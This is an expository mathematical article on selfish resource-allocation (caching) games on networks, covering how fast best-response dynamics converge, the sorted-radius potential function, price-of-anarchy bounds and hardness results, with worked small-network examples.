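# Best-response dynamics in resource-allocation games on networks: how fast they settle and how close they come to the social optimum

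## A game in which each agent on a network stores one resource

A resource-allocation game on a network models a group whose members each need many things but have room to keep only a few. Each member decides what to keep and fetches the rest from the nearest member who has it. The model belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Computer scientists have applied it mainly to file sharing and to web caches, which are local stores of copied files. In best-response dynamics, members take turns switching to whatever suits them best at that moment, ignoring the effect on others and what others may do next. Researchers study where this process ends and how the outcome compares with what a planner in charge of the whole group could arrange.

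*Cache Me If You Can* (Gopalakrishnan, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2010) introduces the subject with a film-sharing service. Disk space is limited, so each user must choose which films to store and which to get from others. A film on a close friend's disk is easy to reach and hardly worth storing again, so the space is better used for a film that only a distant stranger holds. Each user's best choice therefore depends on what nearby users store. When one user replaces a film, the neighbours may want to change their own collections in turn, and it is not obvious that these changes ever stop.

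### The model

The network has $n$ agents joined by two-way links. The distance $d(i,j)$ between agents $i$ and $j$ is the number of links on a shortest path between them, and the diameter $D$ is the largest distance in the network. Each agent stores exactly one of $k$ different resources. An allocation $P=(P_1,\dots,P_n)$ lists the resource each agent stores.

Every agent needs every resource, and needs them all equally. It has its own resource at no cost and gets each of the others from the nearest holder, at a cost equal to the distance. Write $d_i(x)$ for the distance from agent $i$ to the nearest other agent that stores resource $x$. The access cost of agent $i$ is then

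$$C_i(P)=\sum_{x\neq P_i} d_i(x),$$

and the social cost is the sum of all the access costs, $C(P)=\sum_i C_i(P)$. An optimal allocation makes the social cost as small as possible.

The agents act selfishly only in choosing what to store. Each agent serves every request for its resource without payment, and serving many requests is no harder than serving one. Etesami and Başar (2014), in *Pure Nash Equilibrium in A Capacitated Resource Allocation Game with Binary Preferences*, interpret the agents as service providers. A customer may ask a provider for any resource, and a provider that does not have it borrows it from the closest one that does, at a cost proportional to the number of links the search crosses. A provider that cannot predict what the next customer will want has reason to weigh all resources equally.

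The model assumes that all resources have the same size because, with different sizes, even a single agent's choice becomes a version of the knapsack problem (which items to pack in a limited space). That problem is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method for it is known. The assumption of equal need matters more, because it guarantees that a resting point exists. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues start from a wider model in which agent $i$ asks for each resource at its own rate, and each distance counts in proportion to the rate. In that model, with three or more resources, there are networks on which the agents never reach a resting point, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given case has one is NP-complete.

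The distance to a resource that nobody stores has to be defined separately. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues add a very distant server that holds every resource. Etesami and Başar (2015), in *An Approximation Algorithm and Price of Anarchy*, instead set the distance to a missing resource at $D+1$ for every agent, one more than the largest real distance, which gives some agent a reason to store it. If there are fewer agents than resources, they all store different ones and there is nothing left to study, so we assume from here on that $n$ is at least $k$.

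### Agents with several slots

Real disks hold more than one film, so the model replaces an agent that has $c$ slots with $c$ agents that have one slot each. The distance between any two of these copies is zero, and each copy is as far from the other agents as the original was. Each copy can access whatever the other copies store at distance zero, so it has the same access cost as the original agent had with the combined collection.

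Suppose a user has two slots and there are four films. The nearest other holders of films $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 1, 3, 2 and 5 steps away. If the user keeps $a$ and $c$, the access cost is $3+5=8$. Now replace the user with two copies that have one slot each. The copy that holds $a$ does best to switch to $d$, which lowers the cost to $1+3=4$. The copy that holds $c$ then switches to $b$, which lowers it to $1+2=3$. The user now holds the two films that are farthest away elsewhere, which is the best pair. Single swaps always lead to the best collection because each film saves a fixed amount (its distance), whatever else the user holds. So when no single copy can improve by switching, the original user cannot improve by changing several slots at once either.

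The replacement makes the number of agents equal to the total number of slots, so Etesami and Başar substitute that total for $n$ when they extend their bounds on convergence time to agents with several slots. It also changes the social cost, which now counts an agent with five slots five times. If all agents have the same number of slots, this multiplies every allocation's cost by the same factor and doesn't affect comparisons between allocations. Otherwise it gives extra weight to agents with more slots.

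### Cost falls by exactly what the radius gains

The radius $r_i(P)$ of agent $i$ is its distance to the nearest other agent storing the same resource, so $r_i(P)=d_i(P_i)$. If no other agent stores that resource, the radius is $D$ by convention. Nearly all proven results about this game depend on a simple relation between radius and cost.

To derive it, add up $d_i(x)$ over all $k$ resources, including the one that agent $i$ itself stores, and call the total $S_i$. This total depends only on where the other agents have put things, so agent $i$ can do nothing about it. Storing a resource strikes one term from the sum, and the term it strikes is the agent's radius. Hence

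$$C_i(P)=S_i-r_i(P).$$

If agent $i$ now switches and everyone else stays put, the allocation changes from $P$ to some $Q$ and $S_i$ remains the same. Subtracting gives

$$C_i(P)-C_i(Q)=r_i(Q)-r_i(P).$$

The agent's cost falls by exactly the amount its radius grows. Its best response, the choice with the lowest cost while all other agents keep their choices, is therefore to store the resource whose nearest other holder is farthest away. The agent can find this resource by comparing $k$ distances and taking the largest, without computing any sums.

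Etesami and Başar point out that this turns the game into one where each agent picks one of $k$ colours and wants to be as far as possible from the nearest agent with the same colour. This description doesn't mention fetching, but the agents' costs still come from it.

The relation is always exact in Etesami and Başar (2014), where the value $n$ is both the cost of a missing resource and the radius of a sole holder. With the later values, $D+1$ for a missing resource and $D$ for a sole holder's radius, it is off by one when an agent whose resource has another holder takes up a missing one, because the cost falls by one more than the radius grows. A sole holder never gains by dropping its resource, since its cost would rise by $D+1$ for that resource and fall by at most $D+1$ for the one it takes up. A resource that is present therefore stays present as long as agents only make switches that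 lower their own cost. Agents then take up a missing resource at most $k-1$ times, and the relation holds exactly at every other switch.

### Moves, equilibria and two yardsticks

A move is one agent's switch to a choice that strictly lowers its own cost. Agents move one at a time because simultaneous moves can cycle forever. Suppose two linked agents both store $a$, and a resource $b$ is also available. Each would gain by switching to $b$ if the other kept $a$. If they switch together, both store $b$ and face the same incentive to switch back to $a$.

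An equilibrium, or pure Nash equilibrium, is an allocation in which no agent can gain by switching to another resource. Equivalently, for every agent, the nearest other agent storing the same resource is at least as far away as the nearest agent storing any other resource. Every resource is stored somewhere at an equilibrium. If one were missing, the $n$ agents would store at most $k-1$ different resources, so two of them would store the same resource, and either would gain by switching to the missing one.

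For this game, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found a potential function, a quantity that changes in the same direction at every selfish move. The moves can therefore never return to an earlier allocation, and since there are only $k^n$ allocations, they must stop at an equilibrium.

The price of anarchy measures the loss from selfish choices as the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the social cost of an optimal allocation. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal. Etesami and Başar proved that the price of anarchy is at most 3 for this game.

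### Six agents on a path

Suppose six agents stand in a row, each linked to the next, and there are three resources $a$, $b$ and $c$. They start from the allocation $(a,a,b,b,c,c)$. Agent 1 has $a$, and its nearest copies of $b$ and $c$ are two steps away at agent 3 and four steps away at agent 5, so its cost is $2+4=6$. Agent 2 has cost $1+3=4$ and agent 3 has cost $1+2=3$. By symmetry, agents 4, 5 and 6 have costs 3, 4 and 6, so the social cost is $6+4+3+3+4+6=26$.

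The table follows four moves, each of them a best response.

| Move | Allocation | Mover's radius | Access costs, agents 1 to 6 | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $(a,a,b,b,c,c)$ | | 6, 4, 3, 3, 4, 6 | 26 |
| Agent 1 takes $c$ | $(c,a,b,b,c,c)$ | 1 to 4 | 3, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 | 21 |
| Agent 6 takes $a$ | $(c,a,b,b,c,a)$ | 1 to 4 | 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 3 | 16 |
| Agent 3 takes $c$ | $(c,a,c,b,c,a)$ | 1 to 2 | 4, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 17 |
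| Agent 1 takes $b$ | $(b,a,c,b,c,a)$ | 2 to 3 | 3, 2, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 15 |

Agent 1 starts with a copy of $a$ next to agent 2's copy. The nearest other holders of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1, 2 and 4 steps away, so it switches to $c$. Its radius grows by 3 and its cost falls by 3, from 6 to 3. Agent 2's cost falls by 2 without it switching, because $c$ is now one step away. Agent 6 makes the same kind of switch at the other end, with the same gains for itself and for agent 5.

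Agent 3's move, by contrast, raises the social cost. It shares $b$ with its neighbour agent 4, and its best response is to take $c$, whose nearest holders are two steps away on either side. This lowers its cost from 3 to 2. But agents 1 and 2 had been getting $b$ from agent 3 and must now go one step further, to agent 4, so their costs each rise by 1 and the social cost rises from 16 to 17. The relation between cost and radius covers only the agent that moves. For the other agents, the resource it drops may become harder to reach and the one it takes up easier, and the moving agent has no reason to consider these effects. Since the social cost has now both fallen and risen, it is not a potential function for this game.

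Agent 1's earlier move had given it a radius of 4, but agent 3's new copy of $c$ cut that to 2. The nearest other $b$ is three steps away, so agent 1 moves a second time, to $b$. This lowers its cost and agent 2's by 1 each, and the social cost is now 15.

The process stops at $(b,a,c,b,c,a)$. The six agents have radii 3, 4, 2, 3, 2, 4, which exceed their distances to the farthest resource they do not store, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2. No agent can gain by switching alone, so this allocation is an equilibrium.

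This equilibrium is not optimal. The allocation $(a,b,c,a,b,c)$ gives access costs of 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, a total of 14. No allocation has a lower total, because an agent at either end of the row has only one neighbour and so has an access cost of at least $1+2$, and every other agent has an access cost of at least $1+1$. The optimal allocation is also an equilibrium, because every agent has radius 3 and finds every other resource within two steps.

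The equilibrium the agents reach depends on which agents move and in what order. Suppose agent 2 takes $c$, then agent 4 takes $a$, then agent 6 takes $b$. Each move is a best response, and the social cost falls from 26 to 24, then 17, then 14, at the optimal allocation $(a,c,b,a,c,b)$. If instead, from the same start, agent 3 takes $c$, then agent 2 takes $b$, then agent 6 takes $a$, each move is again a best response. But the social cost goes from 26 to 23, then 24, then 16, and the process stops at $(a,b,c,b,c,a)$.

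That last equilibrium is the worst one for this row. Two neighbours cannot store the same resource at an equilibrium, because each would have radius 1 and would need to find all three resources among itself and its neighbours. It has at most two neighbours, and one of them duplicates its own resource. Agents 1 and 3 cannot store the same resource either, because agent 1 would have radius 2 and the third resource would be farther away than that. So the first three agents store three different resources, and by symmetry so do the last three. Call the first three $a,b,c$. The last three are $abc$, $acb$, $bac$ or $bca$, since starting with $c$ would put two copies side by side. All four are equilibria, with social costs 14, 15, 15 and 16 respectively. The price of anarchy for this row is $16/14$, or about 1.14.

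### Where the model comes from

Chun, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2004), in *Selfish Caching in Distributed Systems*, studied servers that could store any number of files but incurred a fixed cost for each copy. Without a storage limit, a server can decide about each file separately, so the game splits into a separate game for each file. These games typically produce too few copies, because each server prefers to use another server's copy. Chun and colleagues suggested storage limits as future work and noted that the game would then no longer split by file, since storing one file takes up room for another.

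Gopalakrishnan and colleagues studied that case as the capacitated selfish replication game. They mostly asked whether equilibria exist and whether an algorithm can find one quickly, for many kinds of networks and preferences. Etesami and Başar studied the version with equal need, called the binary-preference game, on a network of plain links. Their 2014 paper analyzes how fast the agents settle, and their 2015 paper adds the price of anarchy.

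With six agents, one can follow every move by hand. In a network of thousands, a single switch may shrink the radii of several other agents, as agent 3's did to agent 1, and those agents may then move and disturb others. How many moves can it take, in terms of $n$, $k$ and $D$, before every agent is content? How much higher can their total cost then be than under an optimal allocation?

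## Why selfish moves always come to a stop

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that the list of all the radii, sorted from smallest to largest, rises at every move. Neither the social cost nor the sum of the radii can show that the moves must end, because both sometimes rise and sometimes fall. In the six-agent example the social cost fell, rose and fell again, and over the four moves of the table the sum of the radii runs 6, 13, 18, 19, 18.

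### The sorted list of radii

Suppose agent $i$ raises its radius from $r$ to $r'$ by replacing resource $a$ with resource $b$. The effect on another agent $j$'s radius depends on which resource $j$ stores.

- If $j$ stores neither $a$ nor $b$, its radius stays the same.
- If $j$ stores $a$, there is now one copy fewer, so its radius stays the same or grows.
- If $j$ stores $b$, there is now a new copy at agent $i$, and the radius of $j$ becomes the smaller of its old value and $d(i,j)$. But $r'$ is the distance from $i$ to the nearest other holder of $b$, so $d(i,j)$ is at least $r'$.

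A move can therefore shrink other agents' radii, but never below $r'$, and a radius already below $r'$ does not shrink.

We compare the sorted lists before and after the move in dictionary order, where the first entry that differs decides which list is higher. For any value $v$ below $r'$, the number of agents with a radius of at most $v$ cannot go up, because nobody's radius falls to a value below $r'$. For $v=r$ this number goes down, because agent $i$ is no longer counted. So the entries that were below $r'$ either stay the same or rise, and at least one rises. These entries come first in the list, so the new list is higher whatever happens to the later entries.

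The table below gives the lists for the six-agent example, where $D=5$. The last column gives each list's position among all 210 possible lists in dictionary order.

| Allocation | Radii of agents 1 to 6 | Sorted list | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,a,b,b,c,c)$ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | (1,1,1,1,1,1) | 1 |
| $(c,a,b,b,c,c)$ | 4, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | (1,1,1,1,4,5) | 14 |
| $(c,a,b,b,c,a)$ | 4, 4, 1, 1, 4, 4 | (1,1,4,4,4,4) | 66 |
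| $(c,a,c,b,c,a)$ | 2, 4, 2, 5, 2, 4 | (2,2,2,4,4,5) | 144 |
| $(b,a,c,b,c,a)$ | 3, 4, 2, 3, 2, 4 | (2,2,3,3,4,4) | 150 |

The third move, by agent 3, raises the social cost. It increases agent 3's radius from 1 to 2 and cuts the radii of agents 1 and 5 from 4 to 2, no lower than agent 3's new radius. The list still rises because the two 1s at its front are gone.

The sorted list rises at every move, so it is a potential function, and the moves must end at an equilibrium. The argument relies only on the mover's radius growing, so it holds for any order of moves and for agents who take some improvement rather than the best one.

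The convention for missing resources allows one exception. If the nearest other holder of an agent's resource is $D$ steps away and the agent switches to a missing resource, its radius stays at $D$ and the list doesn't change. By the earlier count, this happens at most $k-1$ times.

### Counting the lists

The same proof limits the number of moves. Each radius is a whole number from 1 to $D$, and a sorted list is settled once we know how many agents have each radius. The number of such lists is

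$$\binom{n+D-1}{n}.$$

With ten agents and a network of diameter 3, the list can take at most 66 values, so it can rise at most 65 times, even though three resources allow $3^{10}=59{,}049$ allocations.

For fixed $D$, the formula is a polynomial in $n$ of degree $D-1$. Etesami and Başar (2015) give the slightly looser bound $O(n^D)$ and describe it as exponentially large, since $D$ may grow with $n$. On a path, where $D=n-1$, there are 43,758 lists for ten agents and about 34 billion for twenty. Twenty agents with three resources have only about 3.5 billion allocations. Since no allocation comes up twice, the number of allocations also bounds the number of moves, and on a long path this bound can be tighter than the count of lists.

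The number of lists is also only an upper bound on how many a run can visit. The six agents visited five of their 210 lists, and the proof doesn't show whether a run usually skips most of the lists or can be forced to go through them one by one.

### Direction without size

The positions in the table rise by 13, 52, 78 and 6, while the movers gain 3, 3, 1 and 1. The third move raises the list's position the most, although agent 3 gains only 1, because it changes the front entries, which are compared before all the others. Game theorists call such a potential ordinal because its change has the same sign as the mover's gain but not necessarily the same size. An exact potential would change by exactly the amount the mover gains.

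If the game had an exact potential, selfish play would stop after at most $n(D-1)$ moves. At most $n$ switches turn any allocation into any other, and each switch changes the mover's radius by at most $D-1$, so the potential's values could differ by at most $n(D-1)$. Each selfish move would raise the potential by at least 1, because it raises the mover's radius by at least 1.

But this game has no exact potential, as four agents in a row show. Start from $(a,a,a,b)$.

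1. Agent 1 takes $b$, and its radius goes from 1 to 3.
2. Agent 2 takes $b$, and its radius stays at 1.
3. Agent 1 returns to $a$, and its radius goes from 1 to 2.
4. Agent 2 returns to $a$, and its radius goes from 2 to 1.

The four switches return the allocation to where it began, but the changes add up to $2+0+1-1=2$. An exact potential would have to match the change at every switch, including those that are not selfish moves, so none can exist here, because it would need two different values for the same allocation.

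From their potential, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues conclude only that finding an equilibrium belongs to PLS, the class of problems where the goal is a solution that no single small change can improve. No fast method is known for the hardest problems in PLS. A problem can belong to PLS without being one of the hardest, and a later section uses a link to graph cuts to examine whether this one is.

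### What the proof needs

The argument requires only that the distance from $i$ to $j$ equal the distance from $j$ to $i$, and that an agent gain exactly when its radius grows. It therefore works for any symmetric table of distances, even without actual links. With arbitrary distances, though, the number of lists depends on how many different distances there are, which can be up to $n(n-1)/2$.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that the result also holds for binary demand, where each agent wants some set of resources equally and has no use for the rest. They add a new first entry to the list, the number of agents that store a resource they want. An agent that swaps an unwanted resource for a wanted one raises this number. An agent that already stores a wanted resource only switches to another wanted one, which leaves the number unchanged, so the earlier argument applies.

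The table gives the full classification. In a directed network, the distance from $i$ to $j$ may differ from the distance from $j$ to $i$. NP-complete here means that a proposed equilibrium is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method for deciding whether one exists.

| Demand and number of resources | Undirected network | Directed network |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, two | Always an equilibrium; polynomial time to find | May have none; polynomial time to decide |
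| Binary, three or more | Always an equilibrium; finding one is in PLS | May have none; NP-complete to decide |
| Unequal, two | Always an equilibrium; polynomial time to find | May have none; NP-complete to decide |
| Unequal, three or more | May have none; NP-complete to decide. Hierarchical networks always have one, and finding it takes polynomial time | May have none; NP-complete to decide |

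**One-way distances.** Three agents $A$, $B$ and $C$ form a ring in which $A$ can fetch from $B$ at distance 1, $B$ from $C$ and $C$ from $A$. Fetching in the other direction means going round the ring, at distance 2. Each agent stores one of two resources and wants both equally. An agent is content only if the next agent in the ring stores the other resource. Three agents in a ring cannot alternate between two resources, so there is no equilibrium. From $(a,a,b)$, the agents move in the order $A$, $C$, $B$, $A$, $C$, $B$ and return to where they started.

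The sorted list fails here because it takes two steps to get from $A$ to $C$ but only one to get from $C$ to $A$. When $A$ takes $b$, its radius rises from 1 to 2, while $C$'s radius falls to 1, which is below $A$'s new radius.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues consider a directed network in which every agent can reach every other and wants both of two resources. They show that an equilibrium exists exactly when the network contains a directed cycle of even length. At an equilibrium, each agent has a link to some agent with the other resource. Following these links eventually leads round a cycle, and because the resources alternate along it, its length is even. Conversely, if there is an even cycle, its agents can alternate between the two resources. The remaining agents then choose in turn, working outwards from the cycle, so that each links to an agent that has already chosen and stores the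 other resource. Whether a network could be tested for an even cycle in polynomial time was a well-known open problem until mathematicians found a method in the late 1990s.

In the wider model, where agents need resources at different rates, an agent saves most by storing the resource with the largest product of rate and distance to the nearest other holder. This product is the resource's worth to the agent. The following undirected example has three agents, three resources and a server that always holds every resource.

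| Agent | Distances | Rates |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 5 to $B$, 4 to $C$, 10 to the server | 9 for $a$, 20 for $c$ |
| $B$ | 5 to $A$, 6 to $C$, 6 to the server | 10 for $b$, 11 for $c$ |
| $C$ | 4 to $A$, 6 to $B$, 12 to the server | 4 for $b$, 7 for $c$ |

Only $A$ wants $a$, so it is always worth $9\times 10=90$ to $A$. Resource $c$ is worth 80 to $A$ if $C$ stores it and at least 100 otherwise. So $A$ stores $c$ unless $C$ does.

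Resource $b$ is always worth 60 to $B$, while $c$ is worth 55 if $A$ stores it and 66 if not. So $B$ stores $b$ exactly when $A$ stores $c$.

If $B$ stores $b$, then $b$ is worth 24 to $C$ and $c$ is worth at least 28. If $B$ stores $c$, then $b$ is worth 48 to $C$ and $c$ is worth at most 42. So $C$ stores $c$ exactly when $B$ stores $b$.

There is no equilibrium. If $A$ stores $c$, $B$ wants $b$, so $C$ wants $c$, and $A$ then wants $a$ instead. If $A$ stores $a$, $B$ wants $c$, so $C$ wants $b$, and $A$ wants $c$ again.

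The earlier proof fails when $B$ switches from $b$ to $c$ while $C$ stores $c$. The value of what $B$ stores rises from 60 to 66, and the value of what $C$ stores falls from 84 to 42. Under equal demand, the 6 units of distance between $B$ and $C$ would count the same for both, so $C$'s value would not have fallen below $B$'s new value. Here that distance counts as 66 for $B$ and 42 for $C$.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues translate logical formulas into networks to show that it is hard to decide whether a network has an equilibrium. A formula consists of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to hold. Two agents placed very close together represent each variable. They always store different resources, $a$ or $b$, and which agent stores which determines whether the variable is true or false. A clause agent stores $b$ exactly when at least one of its three statements holds.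 An agent $S$ stores $a$ exactly when all clause agents store $b$. The construction also includes a small network that can settle only if $S$ stores $a$. The whole network therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the formula can be satisfied, and nobody knows a fast way to decide that for formulas in general.

The distances that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues print for the small undirected network contain a mistake. When $S$ stores $b$, their three agents can still settle at $c$, $c$ and $b$, because the second can fetch $b$ from $S$ at distance 3 and gains nothing by switching. The theorem still holds, because the example above can replace their network, with $S$ at distance 8 from $A$, 6 from $B$ and 12 from $C$. If $S$ stores $a$, that resource is worth only 72 to $A$, so $A$ keeps $c$ whatever $C$ does, $B$ keeps $b$, $C$ keeps $c$, and none of them gains by switching. If $S$ stores $b$,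 the comparisons above do not change, and the three never settle.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also let agents store fractions of resources. Some file-sharing systems do this by splitting a file into coded pieces, so that anyone with enough pieces can rebuild it. With fractional storage, an equilibrium always exists, even in directed networks with unequal demand. The proof uses a general theorem about games with continuous choices and doesn't show how a sequence of moves would reach the equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in a class where every problem has a solution, and no fast method for it is known.

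### Hierarchical networks and fictional players

In a hierarchical network, the agents are at the ends of a tree's branches, like flats grouped into buildings and buildings into cities. Each branching point has a number, and these numbers never decrease towards the root. The distance between two agents is the number at the point where their branches meet, so all the flats in one building are equally far from any given flat in another. Designers of content-delivery systems often describe their costs this way.

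Earlier work had proved the existence of equilibria only for single-level hierarchies. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved that every hierarchical network has an equilibrium, even with unequal demand, and gave an algorithm that finds one. The algorithm adds fictional players that each store one fixed resource and never switch, then removes them while keeping the real agents in equilibrium.

1. At every branching point, attach one fictional player for each resource. Each real agent now has a copy of everything as close as any other agent can be, so its best choice doesn't depend on the other real agents. Let each make that choice. This is an equilibrium of the enlarged network.
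2. Pick any fictional player, say one that stores $a$, and find the real agents that would switch to $a$ if it vanished.
3. If there are none, delete the fictional player.
4. If there are some, take the one closest to the fictional player and give it $a$. Delete the fictional player, and put a new one right beside the agent, storing the resource the agent has just given up.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no fictional players remain.

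After step 4, no agent wants to switch. Agents that relied on the resource the switching agent gave up can still get it at the same distance as before. Agents closer to the deleted player than the switching agent is did not want $a$ even with that player gone. For agents farther out, the new copy of $a$ is no farther away than the deleted one was, because the network is a tree, so they have no new reason to want it.

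The algorithm also ends quickly, after at most $nk+n^2k$ steps. Each step either removes a fictional player or gives some agent a resource worth more to it than its old one, and the worth of what an agent stores never falls. There are at most $nk$ fictional players at the start, and this worth can rise at most $nk$ times for each of the $n$ agents.

In a small example, agents $A$ and $B$ are at distance 1 from each other and distance 10 from the server. Both need $a$ at rate 3 and $b$ at rate 1. With fictional copies of both resources at distance 1, both agents store $a$. The fictional players at the upper branching point can be removed because the server is just as close. The fictional $a$ at the lower branching point can also be removed, since neither agent would switch. Without the fictional $b$, however, $b$ would be worth 10 to either agent, while their own $a$ is worth only 3. So $A$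 switches to $b$, and a new fictional $a$ appears beside it. This last fictional player can be removed too, because $A$ can get $a$ from $B$ at distance 1 and would not switch back. $A$ then stores $b$ and $B$ stores $a$, which is an equilibrium.

The algorithm requires only two things of agents' preferences. An agent must never prefer a resource to be farther away, and its choice between two resources must depend only on where the nearest other copies are. So one agent may try to minimize the total distance to its resources while another cares only about the distance to the farthest one.

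Gopalakrishnan and colleagues adapt the method to any undirected network with two resources. They start with one fictional holder of each resource at distance 0 from everyone. They then move the holders outwards through the network's distances, from smallest to largest, and let agents switch after each step. This process reaches an equilibrium after at most $n^3$ switches, even with unequal demand.

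Both procedures differ from best-response play because the real agents respond to fictional copies, and whoever runs the algorithm decides which copies to remove and who gets to switch. Until the last copy is gone, the real agents' allocation need not be an equilibrium of the real game. The algorithms prove that an equilibrium exists and that a planner can compute it quickly, but not that agents with unequal demand who start from an arbitrary allocation and take turns will ever reach one.

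## Networks on which few moves are enough

The bound from counting sorted radius lists allows very long runs once the diameter is more than a few steps, but it doesn't reflect how few agents may be able to gain by moving. If there are only two resources, or if all agents are within two steps of each other, each agent moves at most once. With more resources, a rule for the order in which agents move can keep the number of moves proportional to $n$.

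### Two resources

In a connected network with $k=2$, an agent has the lowest possible cost, 1, if a neighbour stores the other resource. So an agent wants to switch only if all its neighbours store the same resource as it does.

Once the agent has switched, it differs from all its neighbours. It will not want to switch back unless all of them change first, and no neighbour will want to change while the agent differs from it. Agents move one at a time, so neither the agent nor any of its neighbours can be the first to move again.

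Each agent therefore moves at most once, and two neighbours never both move, so there are at most $n-1$ moves. A star, in which one central agent is linked to all the others, reaches this bound. If everyone starts with $a$, the $n-1$ outer agents can switch to $b$ one after another, because each has only the centre as a neighbour.

Every equilibrium is also optimal. At an equilibrium each agent has a neighbour with the other resource, so each has a cost of 1 and the social cost is $n$, the lowest possible.

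The $n^3$ bound that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved for two resources also covers links of different lengths, whereas the short proof needs links of equal length. Suppose agents $A$, $B$ and $C$ are in a row, with $B$ at distance 2 from $A$ and distance 1 from $C$, and all three store $a$. First $A$ switches to $b$. Then $B$ switches to $b$, because the nearest other $a$ is at distance 1, at $C$, while the nearest $b$ is at distance 2, at $A$. For $A$, the nearest other $b$ is now at distance 2 and the nearest $a$ is at distance 3, so $A$ moves a second time, back to $a$.

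### Diameter two

Suppose the network has diameter 2 and $k$ is arbitrary. As long as some resource is missing, every best response takes a missing one, and the agent then keeps it. Once all resources are present, each is within two steps of every agent, so an agent can gain only by increasing its radius from 1 to 2.

A move never shrinks another agent's radius below the mover's new radius, which here is at least 2. An agent that has moved therefore never returns to radius 1. Each agent moves at most once, so the process ends after at most $n$ moves. The star has diameter 2, so this bound is too high by at most one.

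Many networks have such a small diameter. Etesami and Başar point to random networks, in which each pair of agents is linked independently with probability $p$. If $p\geq\sqrt{c\ln n/n}$ for some $c>2$, the diameter is almost certainly at most 2 when $n$ is large. For a thousand agents the threshold is about 0.12, or roughly 120 links per agent. Real social networks have far fewer links per person, and their diameters are small but larger than 2.

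### The agent with the smallest radius goes first

For other networks, Etesami and Başar restrict the order of play. Their least-best-response rule selects an agent with the smallest radius among those that want to switch, breaking ties arbitrarily, and that agent makes its best response. The idea is that the sorted list of radii rises most when its front entries change.

Under this rule, no agent with a radius of $k$ or more ever moves. Suppose agent $i$ has radius $r$ and is about to replace $a$ with $b$, whose nearest holder is $r'>r$ steps away. Consider the first $r$ agents, starting with $i$, on a shortest path from $i$ to the nearest other holder of $a$.

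- None of them stores $b$, because they are all less than $r'$ steps from $i$.
- No two of them store the same resource. Suppose the agents $s$ and $t$ steps from $i$ did, with $s<t<r$. The nearer one would have a radius of at most $t-s$, while its nearest $b$ would be at least $r'-s$ steps away. It would want to switch, and its radius is smaller than $r$, so the rule would have selected it before $i$.

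The path therefore contains $r$ different resources, and $b$ is another. So $r+1\leq k$, and the mover's radius is at most $k-1$. It is also at most $D$, since a player who is the only one holding a resource never moves.

Under the rule, only the first $k-1$ radii matter for the count, and Etesami and Başar conclude that play ends within $n^{k-1}$ moves on any network. The exponent now depends on the number of resources, $k$, instead of the diameter. For fixed $k$ the bound is polynomial in $n$, but it can still be large, reaching $10^{21}$ moves for a thousand agents and eight resources.

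### Up to four resources

With at most four resources, the bound falls to $n\min(k-1,D)$, which is at most $3n$. A thousand agents with four resources on a network of diameter 20 need at most 3,000 moves, whereas counting the sorted lists alone would give a bound of about $10^{40}$.

Under the rule, when an agent with radius $r$ moves, every agent with a smaller radius is already content. The proof depends on these agents staying content after the move, because the radius of the moving agents then never goes down. While it stays at $r$, each move takes one agent out of the group with radius $r$ and brings nobody in, so this stage lasts at most $n$ moves. (For this count a sole holder has radius $n$, as in Etesami and Başar's 2014 paper, so that every move raises the mover's radius.) There are at most $\min(k-1,D)$ stages.

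We still have to check whether a move can give a content agent with a smaller radius a reason to switch. Suppose $i$ moves from $a$ to $b$ and its radius rises from $r$ to $r'$. Suppose also that agent $j$, which stores $c$ and has radius $s<r$, was content before the move and now has a reason to switch.

1. Only $a$ has become harder to reach, so $j$ wants $a$, and $i$ had been the only holder of $a$ within $s$ steps of $j$.
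2. Since $j$ was content, it also had a copy of $b$ within $s$ steps. Going by way of $j$, agent $i$ could reach that copy in at most $d(i,j)+s$ steps. But $i$'s nearest $b$ was $r'$ steps away, and $r'$ is at least $s+2$. So $i$ and $j$ are at least two steps apart, which makes $s$ at least 2 and $r$ at least 3.
3. Resource $c$ is different from $a$, which $j$ lacks, and from $b$, which nobody within $s$ steps of $i$ stores.
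4. Let $u$ be $i$'s neighbour on a shortest path to $j$. It is too close to $i$ to store $a$ or $b$ and too close to $j$ to store $c$. So it stores a fourth resource.
5. Let $w$ be $j$'s neighbour on a shortest path to the nearest $b$. It cannot store $a$, $b$ or $c$, again because each of these is at least two steps from $j$. It is a different agent from $u$, since otherwise $i$ would have had $b$ within $s$ steps. If $w$ stored the same resource as $u$, then $u$ would have a radius of at most $s$ and its nearest $b$ would be at least $s+1$ steps away. The rule would have selected $u$ before $i$. So $w$ stores a fifth resource.

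So with four or fewer resources, a player who is content at a smaller radius is never disturbed. The conclusion of Etesami and Başar's paper says the result holds when the number of resources is "bounded by 5", but their theorem and its proof cover at most four.

With five resources, the argument can fail with seven agents. Agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a ring and store $d$, $c$, $e$ and $c$. Agent 5 is attached to agent 1 and stores $a$, agent 6 is attached to agent 3 and stores $b$, and agent 7 is attached to agent 4 and stores $a$. Only agent 5 wants to switch. Its nearest other $a$ is three steps away and $b$ is four steps away, so it takes $b$. Agent 2, at radius 2, had no reason to switch while every resource was within two steps. Now its nearest $a$ is three steps away, at agent 7, so it switches to $a$. A move from radius 3 has led to a move from radius 2. Here play stops after these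 two moves. In a larger network, such a disturbance could send the process back to an earlier stage, and nobody has shown how often that can happen. Etesami and Başar note that if there are at most $B$ disturbances, the total is of the order of $Bkn$ moves.

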